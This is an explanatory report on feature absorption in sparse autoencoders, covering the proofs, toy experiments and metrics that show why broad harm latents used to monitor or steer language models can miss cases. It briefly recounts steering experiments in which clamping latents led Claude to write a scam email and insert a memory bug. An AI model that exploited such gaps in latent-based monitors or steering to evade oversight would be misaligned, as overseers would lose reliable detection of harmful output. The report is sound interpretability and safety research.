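# Feature absorption: why broad harm and ethics features in sparse autoencoders miss cases

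## What a sparse autoencoder is, and why people look for a harm feature in one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into parts that a person can name. An SAE for a large model can have millions of these parts, called latents. Some respond to a particular city or to errors in computer code. Others respond to texts about violence, fraud or deception in general. People who work on AI safety have hoped to use these broad latents to watch a model for harmful behaviour or to change how it behaves.

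One obstacle is feature absorption, a side effect of SAE training in which a latent for a general concept fails to fire on some inputs where the concept is present, because a more specific latent fires instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption* and found it in every language-model SAE they tested. Their test case was spelling, so their result doesn't establish how far the effect carries over to harm and ethics.

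### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation. Most work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) takes activations from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. A single number in that total has no particular meaning.

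Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which are fixed patterns across the whole list. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept as one direction in the space of possible activations. If the model represents harm this way, the activation for a sentence about poisoning contains some amount of the harm direction, added to the directions for the sentence's other content.

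A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* directions at exact right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly at right angles. A model can use these to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, though the directions then overlap slightly. This is called superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it in very simple networks and left open how much of the result holds for real ones. If it does hold, nobody can find harm in a model's activations by inspecting the numbers one at a time, and some method has to recover the directions first.

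### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE is one such method. It takes an activation *a*, turns it into a much longer list *f* in which nearly every entry is zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. Each latent has its own row in the matrix W_enc, and the product of that row with the activation, plus a constant from b_enc, gives the latent a score. The function σ sets low scores to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has its own column in W_dec, and the rebuilt activation â is the sum of the columns of all active latents, each multiplied by the strength with which its latent fires, plus a constant. Training adjusts both halves to make a loss as small as possible:

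loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ · (sparsity cost of f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second grows with the activity of the latents. The coefficient λ sets their relative weight. Neither term rewards a latent for matching a human concept. Researchers hope that an SAE trained to reconstruct each activation from only a few latents will learn latents that make sense to people.

SAEs impose sparsity in different ways:

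- An L1 SAE adds up the strengths of all active latents and charges for the sum, which also pushes the strengths below their proper values.
- A TopK SAE keeps the *k* highest values and sets the rest to zero, as *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes the operation.
- A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent, zeroes every score that does not exceed it, and charges for the number of latents that remain active.

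*AbsTopK* (2025) shows that the three amount to different penalties, with L1 SAEs penalising the total strength of activations and TopK and JumpReLU SAEs directly penalising the number of active latents. All three are in use. According to *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), OpenAI's public SAEs for the small model GPT-2 use TopK, whereas Llama Scope, a suite for Meta's Llama 3.1, uses JumpReLU. Sparsity is commonly measured by L0, the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means higher sparsity. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. These SAEs have 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a target L0 of 80 or 160, so on average about 0.1 to 1 per cent of the latents are active at a time.

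The encoder determines when a latent fires, and the decoder determines what the latent adds to the reconstruction. They have separate weights, and no term in the loss forces a latent's encoder row and decoder column to agree. Suppose a JumpReLU latent has a threshold of 2 and a decoder column that points exactly along the model's harm direction. If the encoder gives a text a score of 2.1, the latent adds 2.1 times the harm direction, but if the score is 1.9, it adds nothing. Even a text in which harm is strongly present can score below the threshold, because the encoder row can put a negative weight on some other direction that is also present. The reconstruction of that text will then include the harm direction only if a different latent adds it. Someone who inspects only the decoder column will see a perfect match to the harm direction and won't know that the latent misses these texts.

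### Latents and features

The literature often uses "feature" both for a concept inside the model and for the SAE unit meant to track it. In this report, a feature is a concept that the model itself represents, and a latent is one unit of an SAE, which may or may not track a feature.

An SAE's latents do not always match the model's features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Claude could list every London borough, yet the largest SAE had latents for only about 60 per cent of them. In the same SAE, roughly 65 per cent of the latents did not fire once in a sample of ten million tokens. A latent in a small SAE can also correspond to several narrower ones in a larger SAE, a pattern known as feature splitting.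 One latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE corresponds to two in the middle SAE and eleven in the largest. Each SAE is therefore one way of decomposing the model's activity, and a different width or L0 gives a different decomposition. A model may well have a single feature for harm even if a given SAE has no single latent for it.

### How latents get their labels

SAE training produces latents that have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and collect the passages on which the latent activates most strongly. Templeton and colleagues displayed examples from the top 20. Neuronpedia, a public website, has a dashboard of such passages for each latent. Because nobody can read tens of thousands of dashboards, a language model now usually does the first reading. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe how one language model,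 the explainer, writes a label from the examples, and another, the scorer, tests whether the label fits. They object that this leaves language models checking language models with little human oversight.

A reader of top examples learns what the latent does when it fires. The passages on which it stayed silent never appear on the list, so the reader cannot learn how often it failed to fire when it should have. Two standard measures keep these matters apart. Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of true cases that the detector catches. Take an invented set of 1,000 texts, of which 100 are harmful, and a latent with the label "harm":

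| | Latent fires | Latent silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Harmless texts | 5 | 895 | 900 |

The latent fires on 50 texts, and 45 of them are harmful, so its precision is 90 per cent. The dataset contains 100 harmful texts, so its recall is 45 per cent. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and is high only when both are high. Here it is 0.60. Someone who read the 50 texts on which the latent fires would find nearly all of them harmful and would have good reason to accept the label.

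Automated scores may not reveal the problem. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a scoring method in which a judge model writes a description of the latent and then predicts which held-out texts activate it. The score is the share of correct predictions. On the invented set, a judge that predicted activity for every harmful text and no activity for every harmless one would be right on 940 of 1,000 texts, so the latent would score 0.94 despite missing more than half of the harmful ones. The problem would show up if someone deliberately added more harmful texts to the set.

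Templeton and colleagues tested precision, which they call specificity, on four showcased latents. They had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, rate about 1,000 activations of each latent on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly fits), and the strong activations scored well. They acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to measure recall, which they call sensitivity, at scale, and made only a basic check on the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge.

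Two months later, the team ran another test, reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 snippets of text for relevance to each of the four concepts, then checked whether the concept's showcased latent fired anywhere in the highly relevant ones. The bridge came up too rarely to test. The latents for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions mostly did not fire. The brain-science latent missed a passage about the regrowth of nerve fibres in the central nervous system, and the tourism latent missed one about Angkor Wat. Anthropic described the results as preliminary, and they have a fairly innocent explanation. The latents may represent something narrower than their labels, with other latents covering the rest, but anyone who relies on the labels would still miss these cases.

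Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided the problem of loose labels by giving a language model a latent's activating examples without any description. They asked it for ten similar texts and counted how many made the latent fire. In an SAE with a million latents for Google's small model Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the latents they tested had good labels, with an interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of those, 82 (about 6 per cent) had poor recall, firing on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Human raters who did not know where the texts came from judged 79 per cent of the missed texts indistinguishable from real activating examples, compared with 83 per cent for actual examples. The test is lenient because it uses only texts similar to those the latent already catches, whereas a broad harm latent has to catch poisoning,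 blackmail and arson even if its top examples are all about drugs.

### Probes as a yardstick

Measuring a latent's recall requires knowing which inputs contain the concept and whether the model's activations represent it. Researchers use a linear probe for this, which is a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, trained on activations from labelled examples. The probe learns one direction that separates the positive examples from the negative ones. If it detects the concept in an activation where the latent is inactive, the information was present and the latent missed it.

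A *k*-sparse probe is a linear probe that uses only *k* latents of an SAE. Researchers pick the *k* latents that together classify best, then train the probe on those alone. With *k* = 1, the probe measures how well the best single latent classifies. A clear jump in performance at *k* = 2 suggests that the SAE has split the concept between two latents. In the spelling experiments of Chanin and colleagues, no SAE latent matched the ordinary probe. Latents in SAEs with a low L0 tended to have high precision and low recall, and those in SAEs with a high L0 tended to have the reverse.

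Although probes do this well, Templeton and colleagues give two reasons to look for a harm latent. A probe needs a labelled data set for each concept, whereas an SAE is trained once and yields millions of candidate directions, and a few well-chosen prompts can find the relevant one. An SAE can also turn up concepts that nobody thought to label. In their own comparison, probes built from a handful of examples gave directions that they could not interpret and that mostly failed to change the model's behaviour as intended. They add that this is little evidence about probes trained on more data.

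### The safety-relevant latents of 2024

*Scaling Monosemanticity* did much to raise interest in harm latents. It reported latents in Claude 3 Sonnet for security holes and backdoors in code, racist and sexist abuse, flattery, secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns, scam emails and the development of biological weapons. It also reported a general harm latent, which fires on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. This latent turned up in an experiment that asked the model for instructions to make methamphetamine and estimated how much each latent contributed to the word "cannot" in the refusal. The general harm latent contributed the most. This links it to a refusal on one prompt, but the paper does not report how many harmful texts the latent misses.

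The researchers also clamped individual latents, fixing a latent's strength at a chosen value while the model ran so that its decoder column entered the activation in that amount. When they clamped the scam-email latent at ten times its observed maximum, Claude wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write. With the unsafe-code latent at five times its observed maximum, Claude introduced a memory bug into a short program. Interesting effects usually required strengths outside the observed range. The researchers suspected this was because they were changing one latent when several related ones would normally be active together, which matters for broad concepts.

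Templeton and colleagues hoped that such latents might eventually let people tell reliably whether a model is lying, or detect and stop help with biological weapons. One claim they thought worth testing was that suppressing or activating the right latents might give "high assurance" that Claude would not assist with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They were encouraged that some latents respond both to abstract discussion of a concept and to concrete instances of it. If an SAE's training text included abstract discussion of safety concerns, they thought its latents might respond to specific cases too. Feature absorption bears directly on that hope, since the specific cases are where a general latent fails to activate.

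They explicitly cautioned that they had shown only that some latents were plausibly useful for safety, not that any were actually useful. They noted that a model can represent lying without lying. They also warned that "messy feature splitting" could create illusions, because the way an SAE groups fine-grained concepts related to dishonesty might change the conclusions. They had seen no evidence of this at the time.

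Since then, researchers have used latents mainly for monitoring and steering. A monitor measures a latent's strength while the model runs and raises a flag when it passes a set level. Monitoring depends on the encoder, and its main risk is low recall. Steering means raising or lowering a latent to change what the model does. He et al., for instance, used latents to push Qwen3 models towards refusing requests. Steering works through the decoder column, but turning a latent down can remove only what that latent was adding to the model's activations, so it has no effect on inputs where the latent was already inactive.

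## How the sparsity penalty silences a general latent

The activation for a text about poisoning contains at least two features, harm and poisoning. An SAE that has a latent for each can reconstruct the activation by firing both. It can also fire only the poisoning latent, if that latent's decoder column contains both the harm and poisoning directions. The reconstruction is the same, but the sparsity penalty is lower with one active latent than with two. Training for sparsity therefore pushes the SAE towards a harm latent that does not fire on poisoning.

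Chanin and colleagues formalized this argument in a short proof about two features, a parent and a child that never occurs without it. Harm and poisoning fit this description, so harm can serve as the parent and poisoning as the child.

### The proof

The proof assumes that the harm direction f₁ and the poisoning direction f₂ have length 1 and are at right angles, and that each feature is either absent or present at strength 1. Because all poisoning is harmful, there are three kinds of text. A share p₁₁ of texts are about poisoning and have the activation f₁ + f₂. A share p₁₀ are harmful in some other way and have the activation f₁. The rest contain neither feature, so their activation is 0 along both directions.

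The two latents have the following weights, where δ is a number between 0 and 1:

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Poisoning | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

At δ = 0, there is no absorption, and each latent detects and writes its own feature. At δ = 1, absorption is complete, so the harm latent's encoder fully subtracts poisoning and the poisoning latent's decoder adds the whole harm direction.

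Multiplying each encoder by the activation, with f₁ · f₁ = 1 and f₁ · f₂ = 0, gives these results:

- On a poisoning text, the harm latent fires at 1 − δ and the poisoning latent at 1. The output is (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁), which equals f₁ + f₂.
- On any other harmful text, the harm latent fires at 1 and the poisoning latent is silent. The output is f₁.
- On a harmless text, both latents are silent and the output is 0.

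The reconstruction is perfect for every value of δ because the poisoning latent supplies exactly as much of the harm direction as the harm latent leaves out.

The sparsity cost does change. Under the proof's L1 penalty, it is 2 − δ on a poisoning text and 1 on any other harmful text, so the average over all texts is:

cost = p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

The sparsity term falls by p₁₁ for each unit increase in δ. Reconstruction error stays at zero, so the total loss also falls for any positive coefficient λ on the sparsity term.

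Chanin and colleagues also ran experiments on artificial data, in which the parent occurs in 25 per cent of inputs and the child in 5 per cent. With those rates, p₁₁ is 0.05 and p₁₀ is 0.20:

| δ | Harm latent's strength on poisoning texts | Sparsity cost | Harm latent's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.275 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.255 | 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 80% |

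The recall column counts any strength above zero as firing, so recall stays at 100 per cent until the last step. With a threshold of 0.2, the latent would already miss every poisoning text at δ = 0.9. Precision stays at 100 per cent throughout, so the latent's top examples would show no errors at any value of δ.

More children widen the gap. Suppose fraud and arson each occur in another 5 per cent of texts, never overlap with poisoning or each other, and have their own latents. Full absorption then lowers the sparsity penalty from 0.40 to 0.25, and the harm latent's recall drops to 40 per cent because it fires only on kinds of harm for which the SAE has no specific latent.

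### What the proof leaves open

Several of the proof's assumptions are simplifications. In a real model the directions overlap, features vary in strength, and encoders have biases. The proof also assumes that the SAE's other latents handle all other features perfectly. Its main limit is that it compares only SAEs with the weights in the table above. Chanin and colleagues acknowledge this by concluding that training will favour absorption provided the SAE learns weights of this form. The proof does not rule out a quite different set of weights with a lower loss, and it does not show that training reaches δ = 1.

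Part of the reduction in the L1 penalty comes from a longer decoder column. The proof penalizes the strength of the latents but not the length of their columns, and at δ = 1 the poisoning latent's column has length √2. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, points out that without some limit on the columns, an SAE can always reduce its L1 penalty by lengthening them and firing more weakly. A common solution is to hold every column at length 1. The poisoning latent must then fire at √2, or about 1.41, to write both directions, and full absorption lowers the penalty from 0.30 to 0.271. This reduction is about 40 per cent smaller than the one in the proof, but the penalty still falls all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1.

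Dorrell also drops the fixed family of weights and works out which pairs of latents can coexist in an SAE that no small change would improve. For two latents, A and B, Dorrell takes B's strength on each text where A is inactive, subtracts B's overall mean, and rescales the results so that B's lowest possible value is −1. The cosine between the two latents' decoder columns is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the pair to be stable, the negative of that cosine must lie within the range of the rescaled values.

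Let A be a harm latent with no gaps and B a poisoning latent. Wherever A is silent, B is also silent, so the only recorded value is −1 and the cosine has to be 1, which means the two columns would have to be identical. An optimal SAE of this kind therefore can't contain both a complete harm latent and a separate poisoning latent. Absorption removes the conflict by making the two latents mutually exclusive. B is then active on some of the texts where A is silent, so the range widens and the pair becomes stable.

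Dorrell tested the condition on an L1 SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents on the SAE's own training text. This result is consistent with absorption, but an SAE that had split harm entirely into narrower latents would also pass. The same SAE did have violating pairs on French and German Wikipedia and on code, and most of them were hierarchical. Absorption therefore depends on the hierarchy in the SAE's training text, which may differ from the hierarchy in the text a user later monitors. Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so they rule out some outcomes without predicting which of the others training will reach. They also describe an idealised SAE with no restrictions on its encoder.

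### Small SAEs trained on known features

To see what SAEs learn in training, Chanin and colleagues trained small ones on artificial data whose true features they had chosen. The data had four features at right angles in a space of 50 dimensions, and the SAE had four latents, enough for each feature to have its own. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four, and both the encoder and the decoder of each latent matched one true feature.

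The researchers then made one change, allowing the child to occur only with the parent, though still in 5 per cent of inputs. In the new SAE, the parent's latent fired when the parent was present without the child, but not when both were present. Its decoder column still matched the parent's direction perfectly, while the decoder column of the child's latent had become a mixture of parent and child. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features cleanly, so a general failure of training is an unlikely explanation. The parent's latent failed to fire alongside the child because the two features now formed a hierarchy, and the weights followed the pattern that the proof describes for δ = 1.

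In that experiment every feature had a strength of exactly 1 whenever it was present. Chanin and colleagues next let the parent's strength vary, with a variance of 0.1, and obtained what they call partial absorption:

| True strength of parent | True strength of child | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
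| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child's latent writes a nearly fixed amount of the parent's direction, about 0.78, whatever the parent's true strength. The parent's latent adds the remainder, which is 0.22 when the true strength is 1.00 and 0.12 when it is 0.90. When the true strength is 0.75, the child's latent already writes slightly too much, and the parent's latent stays at zero because it can't subtract. Even with the parent's latent adding the remainder, the two strengths in the second row add up to 1.49, compared with 2.00 if each latent had tracked its own feature.

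If this happened to a harm latent, its activation strength on poisoning texts would no longer reflect how much harm they contain. In the toy data, a parent feature at 0.75 would clearly activate its latent when the child is absent, but the same value does not activate it when the child is present.

Strict hierarchies may be rare in real text, so Chanin and colleagues also let the child occur without the parent 5 per cent of the time. The parent's latent then fired at 0.67 instead of 1 when both features were present, so it caught every case, but too weakly. The weights used in the proof help to explain why a few exceptions reduce absorption without ending it. If a share p₀₁ of texts contain the child alone, the child's latent wrongly adds an amount δ of the parent's direction on those texts, which raises the reconstruction error by p₀₁δ². Absorption also lowers the sparsity penalty by λp₁₁δ,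 where λ is the sparsity coefficient and p₁₁ is the share of texts with both features. For small δ this reduction is always larger than the added error, and the total loss is lowest at δ = λp₁₁ ÷ 2p₀₁. Some absorption therefore lowers the loss however many exceptions there are, and the amount grows with λ. The formula gives only the direction of the effect, since a trained SAE can also adjust its weights in other ways.

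### SAEs without an L1 penalty

In SAEs that limit the number of active latents, a weakly active latent counts as much as a strongly active one, so reducing the harm latent's activation lowers the count only if it reaches zero.

Absorption also occurs in batch TopK SAEs, which keep the strongest latents across a batch of inputs, so that each input gets *k* latents on average. Chanin and colleagues trained one on data with twelve features at right angles to one another. The parent occurred in 40 per cent of inputs, the child in 60 per cent of those, and the other ten features independently in 15 per cent of inputs each. With *k* set to 2, the SAE showed a clear absorption pattern.

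The rates suggest that absorption improves the reconstruction itself in this case because it frees latents for other features. An average input contains 2.14 features, slightly more than the two latents that the SAE may use. If the child's latent also covers the parent, an average input needs only 1.90 latents, which fits the budget. Absorption would presumably help less with a larger *k*, but the experiment used only one value.

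### Why the encoder and decoder must differ

An absorbed harm latent detects "harm except poisoning" and writes "harm". It can do this only because its encoder and decoder have separate weights.

Suppose the encoder and decoder weights were tied, so that the harm latent used f₁ − δf₂ for both. On a text about arson, it would fire at 1 and add f₁ − δf₂ to the reconstruction. The reconstruction would then contain a negative amount of poisoning, and the error would be δ². Similarly, if the poisoning latent's shared weights included some of the harm direction, it would start to fire on harmful texts of every kind. Tying the weights is therefore an obvious remedy to try, because silencing the harm latent on poisoning texts would make the reconstruction of other texts less accurate.

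When the encoder and decoder have separate weights, absorption makes the harm latent's encoder and decoder directions differ. At δ = 1 the cosine between them is about 0.71, compared with 1 without absorption. With three absorbed children instead of one, it would be 0.5. Chanin and colleagues suggest that researchers might use this asymmetry to detect absorption, but caution that it can have other causes.

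Absorption requires that a latent's encoder be able to differ from its decoder, and in SAEs trained on language models the two do differ. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measured the cosine between them for each latent in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public suite of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. For the model with 9 billion parameters, the average was about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in early ones. In Llama Scope, the average was well below the Gemma values. It is unknown how much of this difference between encoders and decoders is due to absorption, since an encoder may also have to compensate for overlap with unrelated features.

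### Why the loss gives no warning

People who train SAEs usually judge them by reconstruction error and sparsity. In the worked example, the error is zero with or without absorption, but absorption lowers the average number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25. Anyone who compared the two SAEs on these measures would choose the one whose harm latent misses every poisoning text.

The problem goes beyond absorption. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) shows that when an SAE has more latents than there are features, many different sets of weights give zero reconstruction error, including some in which no latent matches any true feature.

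Tang and colleagues also offer a different explanation of absorption. In their example, one latent responds to three dog breeds and another responds to the fourth, border collies. They prove that hierarchies make such patterns possible, and link these patterns to points where training can get stuck because adjusting only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss. On this account, absorption has a higher loss than the best solution, whereas in the proof by Chanin and colleagues, it has a lower loss than the solution without absorption.

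Better optimisation could free an SAE from absorption if training had merely got stuck there, but it would only make absorption easier to reach if absorption lowers the loss. The analysis by Tang and colleagues leaves out the sparsity penalty and treats features as if they occurred one at a time. A parent is then a group of children with no direction of its own, so the analysis can't describe a poisoning latent that also writes the harm direction. The toy experiments do contain that case, and the simplest reading of them is that absorption lowered the loss, because the same training set-up had recovered all four features without trouble before the hierarchy was introduced.

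### When training finds neither the features nor absorption

Larger synthetic experiments gave less tidy results. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) packed 256 features into 64 dimensions and arranged them in pairs. In some runs none of the pairs were hierarchical, and in others all of them were. Plascencia trained 200 L1 SAEs under a fixed protocol, then another 3,300 with a faster, more common training method. None of the SAEs recovered all the features, and none contained a merged latent, meaning one whose decoder column mixed two features.

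According to Plascencia, Lionel Levine proves in a research agenda that the ideal dictionary for two nested features merges them, with one column for the parent and one for the parent and child combined. Absorption produces the same columns. The proof assumes that the latents can take whatever strengths are best for each input, but a real SAE has to compute them with its encoder. Plascencia concludes that theories about the best possible dictionary may not describe the ones that training finds.

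This result is a good reason not to treat the proof as a forecast. It is weaker evidence that hierarchies are harmless, because these SAEs failed with or without them. In the 200 main runs, the latent closest to a typical true feature had a cosine with it of only about 0.5 to 0.7, and roughly 10 to 28 times too many latents were active. A parent's latent can't have a hole if no latent tracks the parent. The children were also rare, at about one input in a thousand, and in the proof the pressure towards absorption is proportional to how often the child occurs. Reconstruction was still nearly perfect, so measuring its error would not have revealed the failure.

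### A threshold for a different event

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss at any sparsity coefficient above zero. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "absorption" for a different event, in which one general latent replaces the specific ones. They derive a threshold below which this event does not lower the loss, so their result does not contradict the proof.

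In their model, a text can contain several children at once, for example poisoning and blackmail. Each child's direction is v + αrᵢ, where v is the harm direction that all the children share, rᵢ is what is particular to that child, and α is the size of the particular part. The penalty is λ for each active latent. For a text with *k* children, the model compares two ways of coding it:

| | Reconstruction error | Sparsity cost |
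|---|---|---|
| One latent for each child | 0 | λk |
| One harm latent for all of them | α²k | λ |

The single harm latent is cheaper when α²k + λ is less than λk. The two options cost the same at:

λc = α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and about 0.31 for five. Above the threshold, the lowest-loss code keeps a general harm latent that would fire on both poisoning and blackmail, but discards the detail that distinguishes them. The absorption that Chanin and colleagues describe instead keeps that detail and silences the general latent.

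The formula has no solution for *k* = 1, so it does not apply to a text with a single child, the case in the proof. Zhang and colleagues state that their theorem does not predict the kind of absorption that Chanin and colleagues measured, and they attribute that absorption to the dynamics of L1 training. The batch TopK experiment is evidence against this explanation because it produced the same pattern without an L1 penalty. Whatever the cause, training an SAE with λ below λc does not protect against a silent harm latent.

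The evidence for the threshold is mixed. In synthetic data, it was within 15 per cent of the observed transition in all 30 settings, but that check compared the losses of the two codes directly, without training an SAE. Trained TopK SAEs matched the prediction in 12 of 16 settings. In the small language model Pythia-160m, Zhang and colleagues' preregistered test gave a correlation of +0.41, although the theory predicted a negative one. They then developed another measure, which gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers on held-out word families. This measure compares decoder directions, so it doesn't show which texts a latent misses.

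## How absorption is measured in trained language models

The true features of a trained language model are unknown, so researchers cannot compare an SAE's latents with them directly, as they can on artificial data. A linear probe can show that a latent missed a concept, but calling the miss absorption also requires evidence that a more specific latent carries the concept instead. Chanin and colleagues first produced that evidence for a single word.

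### The word "short"

The SAE in this case is part of Gemma Scope. It takes activations from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B and has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. Chanin and colleagues ran the model on a series of such words, and latent 6510 fired on all of them except "short". The model can spell "short", and a linear probe on the same activations classifies it as an S word.

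Latent 1085 fired instead. It responds to variants of one word, such as "short" and "SHORT", and its top examples show no link to spelling in general. Its decoder column still has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction. This is about a fifth of the cosine for latent 6510, the general latent, but latent 1085 fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on the words it detects. Latent 1085 therefore adds about as much of the S direction as latent 6510 would have.

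To find out whether the model uses that contribution, the researchers ablated latents one at a time, setting each latent's strength to zero and letting the rest of the model run. The prompt gave a few words with their first letters and then asked for the first letter of "short". The researchers measured the logit (the model's raw score) of the correct letter minus the mean logit of the other 25. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that inserting the SAE did not itself change the answer. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5.

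Latent 1085 also carries the meaning of "short", so ablating it might have changed the answer by removing that meaning. To test this, the researchers removed only the probe direction from the latent's decoder column and repeated the ablation. Ablating the latent then had no significant effect, so the model's answer had depended on the small spelling component of a latent that appears to represent one word.

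### Why researchers test on spelling

The first letter of a token is a fact, so labels are free and undisputed. The model's vocabulary contains thousands of examples. Gemma 2 2B is good at identifying first letters, and its answer is a single letter, which makes the effect of an ablation easy to measure. The hierarchy also has no exceptions, because the word "short" always starts with S.

Harm has few of these advantages. People disagree about which texts are harmful, and the evidence is often spread across many tokens. The LessWrong forum post *looking for feature absorption automatically* points out that researchers may not know in advance which abstract concepts the model represents, and may struggle to assemble examples for a probe.

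Nearly all published absorption rates are for spelling concepts, which have an unusual structure. Their children are mostly single words, and thousands of them share 26 parents, one for each letter. The children of harm are broad topics such as fraud or poisoning, and the absorption rate for such a concept could be higher or lower.

### The ablation metric

Chanin and colleagues turned the "short" case into a procedure that they could run on hundreds of SAEs. For each letter, it has five steps:

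1. Find the main latents. The researchers train *k*-sparse probes with increasing *k* and keep adding latents as long as each new one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. In one SAE, the letter L has separate latents for "L" and "l", and including both raises the score by about 0.08. This step prevents ordinary feature splitting from counting as absorption.
2. Collect the misses. These are the test tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If a letter has more than 200, the researchers draw a random sample of 200.
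3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on each missed token, using an approximation called integrated gradients.
4. Apply two thresholds. A miss counts as absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorptions by the number of tokens that the probe classified correctly.

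Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 S tokens and the main latents fire on 900 of them. If 40 of the 100 misses have one dominant absorbing latent, the absorption rate is 4 per cent, although the main latents miss 10 per cent of the tokens. The rate is a share of all true cases, and it can be much smaller than the share the main latents miss. Each token in the vocabulary counts once, however often it appears in real text.

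The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting cases and report that nearly any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05, and any margin between 0.5 and 3.0, should work equally well. Typical absorbing latents have a cosine of about 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. Comparing the correct letter with the strongest wrong letter, instead of the mean of all wrong letters, gave nearly the same curve in the first four layers and slightly higher rates.

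The metric undercounts absorption by design. It excludes any token on which a main latent fires at all, so it misses partial absorption, such as in the toy SAE whose parent latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1. It also excludes tokens where absorption is split between two latents, because neither then has a clear lead. Chanin and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to establish that absorption exists, and they describe the result as a conservative baseline.

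The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. In earlier layers, the model gathers information about a word at that word's position. Around layer 18, attention, which moves information between positions, copies the word's first letter to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The answer then no longer depends on the word's position, so ablating a latent there has almost no effect, and the metric would return a rate near zero even if the SAE had absorbed every letter. Chanin and colleagues believe that absorption continues in those layers, but they cannot show it with this method.

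### The projection metric

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of eight tests for SAEs, replaces the ablation with a calculation that works at every layer, a variant Chanin and colleagues had already sketched. Karvonen and colleagues inspected cases by hand and found that in some SAEs most absorption involved a weakly active main latent, several absorbing latents, or both. The ablation metric excludes all these cases.

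Let *p* be the probe's direction, with length 1. A latent with strength *aᵢ* and decoder column *dᵢ* contributes *aᵢ*(*dᵢ* · *p*) to the concept. Write M for the total contribution of the main latents, B for that of the absorbing latents, and T for the amount of *p* in the model's own activation. If the probe classifies the token correctly and M is smaller than T, the token's score is:

score = B / (B + M)

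If M is at least as large as T, the score is zero. The SAE's absorption score is the mean score over all tokens that the probe classifies correctly. Karvonen and colleagues publish one minus this number, so a higher published value means less absorption.

For example, an activation might contain 10 units of the "starts with S" direction. If the main latent supplies 2 of them and other latents supply 6, the projection score is 6 ÷ (2 + 6), or 0.75. The ablation metric would show no absorption, because the main latent is active. In the two-latent proof about harm and poisoning, the projection score on a poisoning text is δ, but the ablation metric would stay at zero until δ reached 1.

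The projection metric drops the causal test. Directions in a crowded space overlap by chance, so a latent can have a positive projection on *p* even if the model never uses it for spelling. The settings that Karvonen and colleagues list do not exclude such latents, because the minimum cosine is −1, the minimum share is 0, and the limit on absorbing latents is the total number of latents in the SAE. Every latent outside the main group with a positive projection therefore adds to B.

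Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a stricter version in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. They count a token as absorbed only if none of the main latents activate and another latent with a cosine of at least 0.025 supplies at least 40 per cent of T. Rates from the two versions are not comparable.

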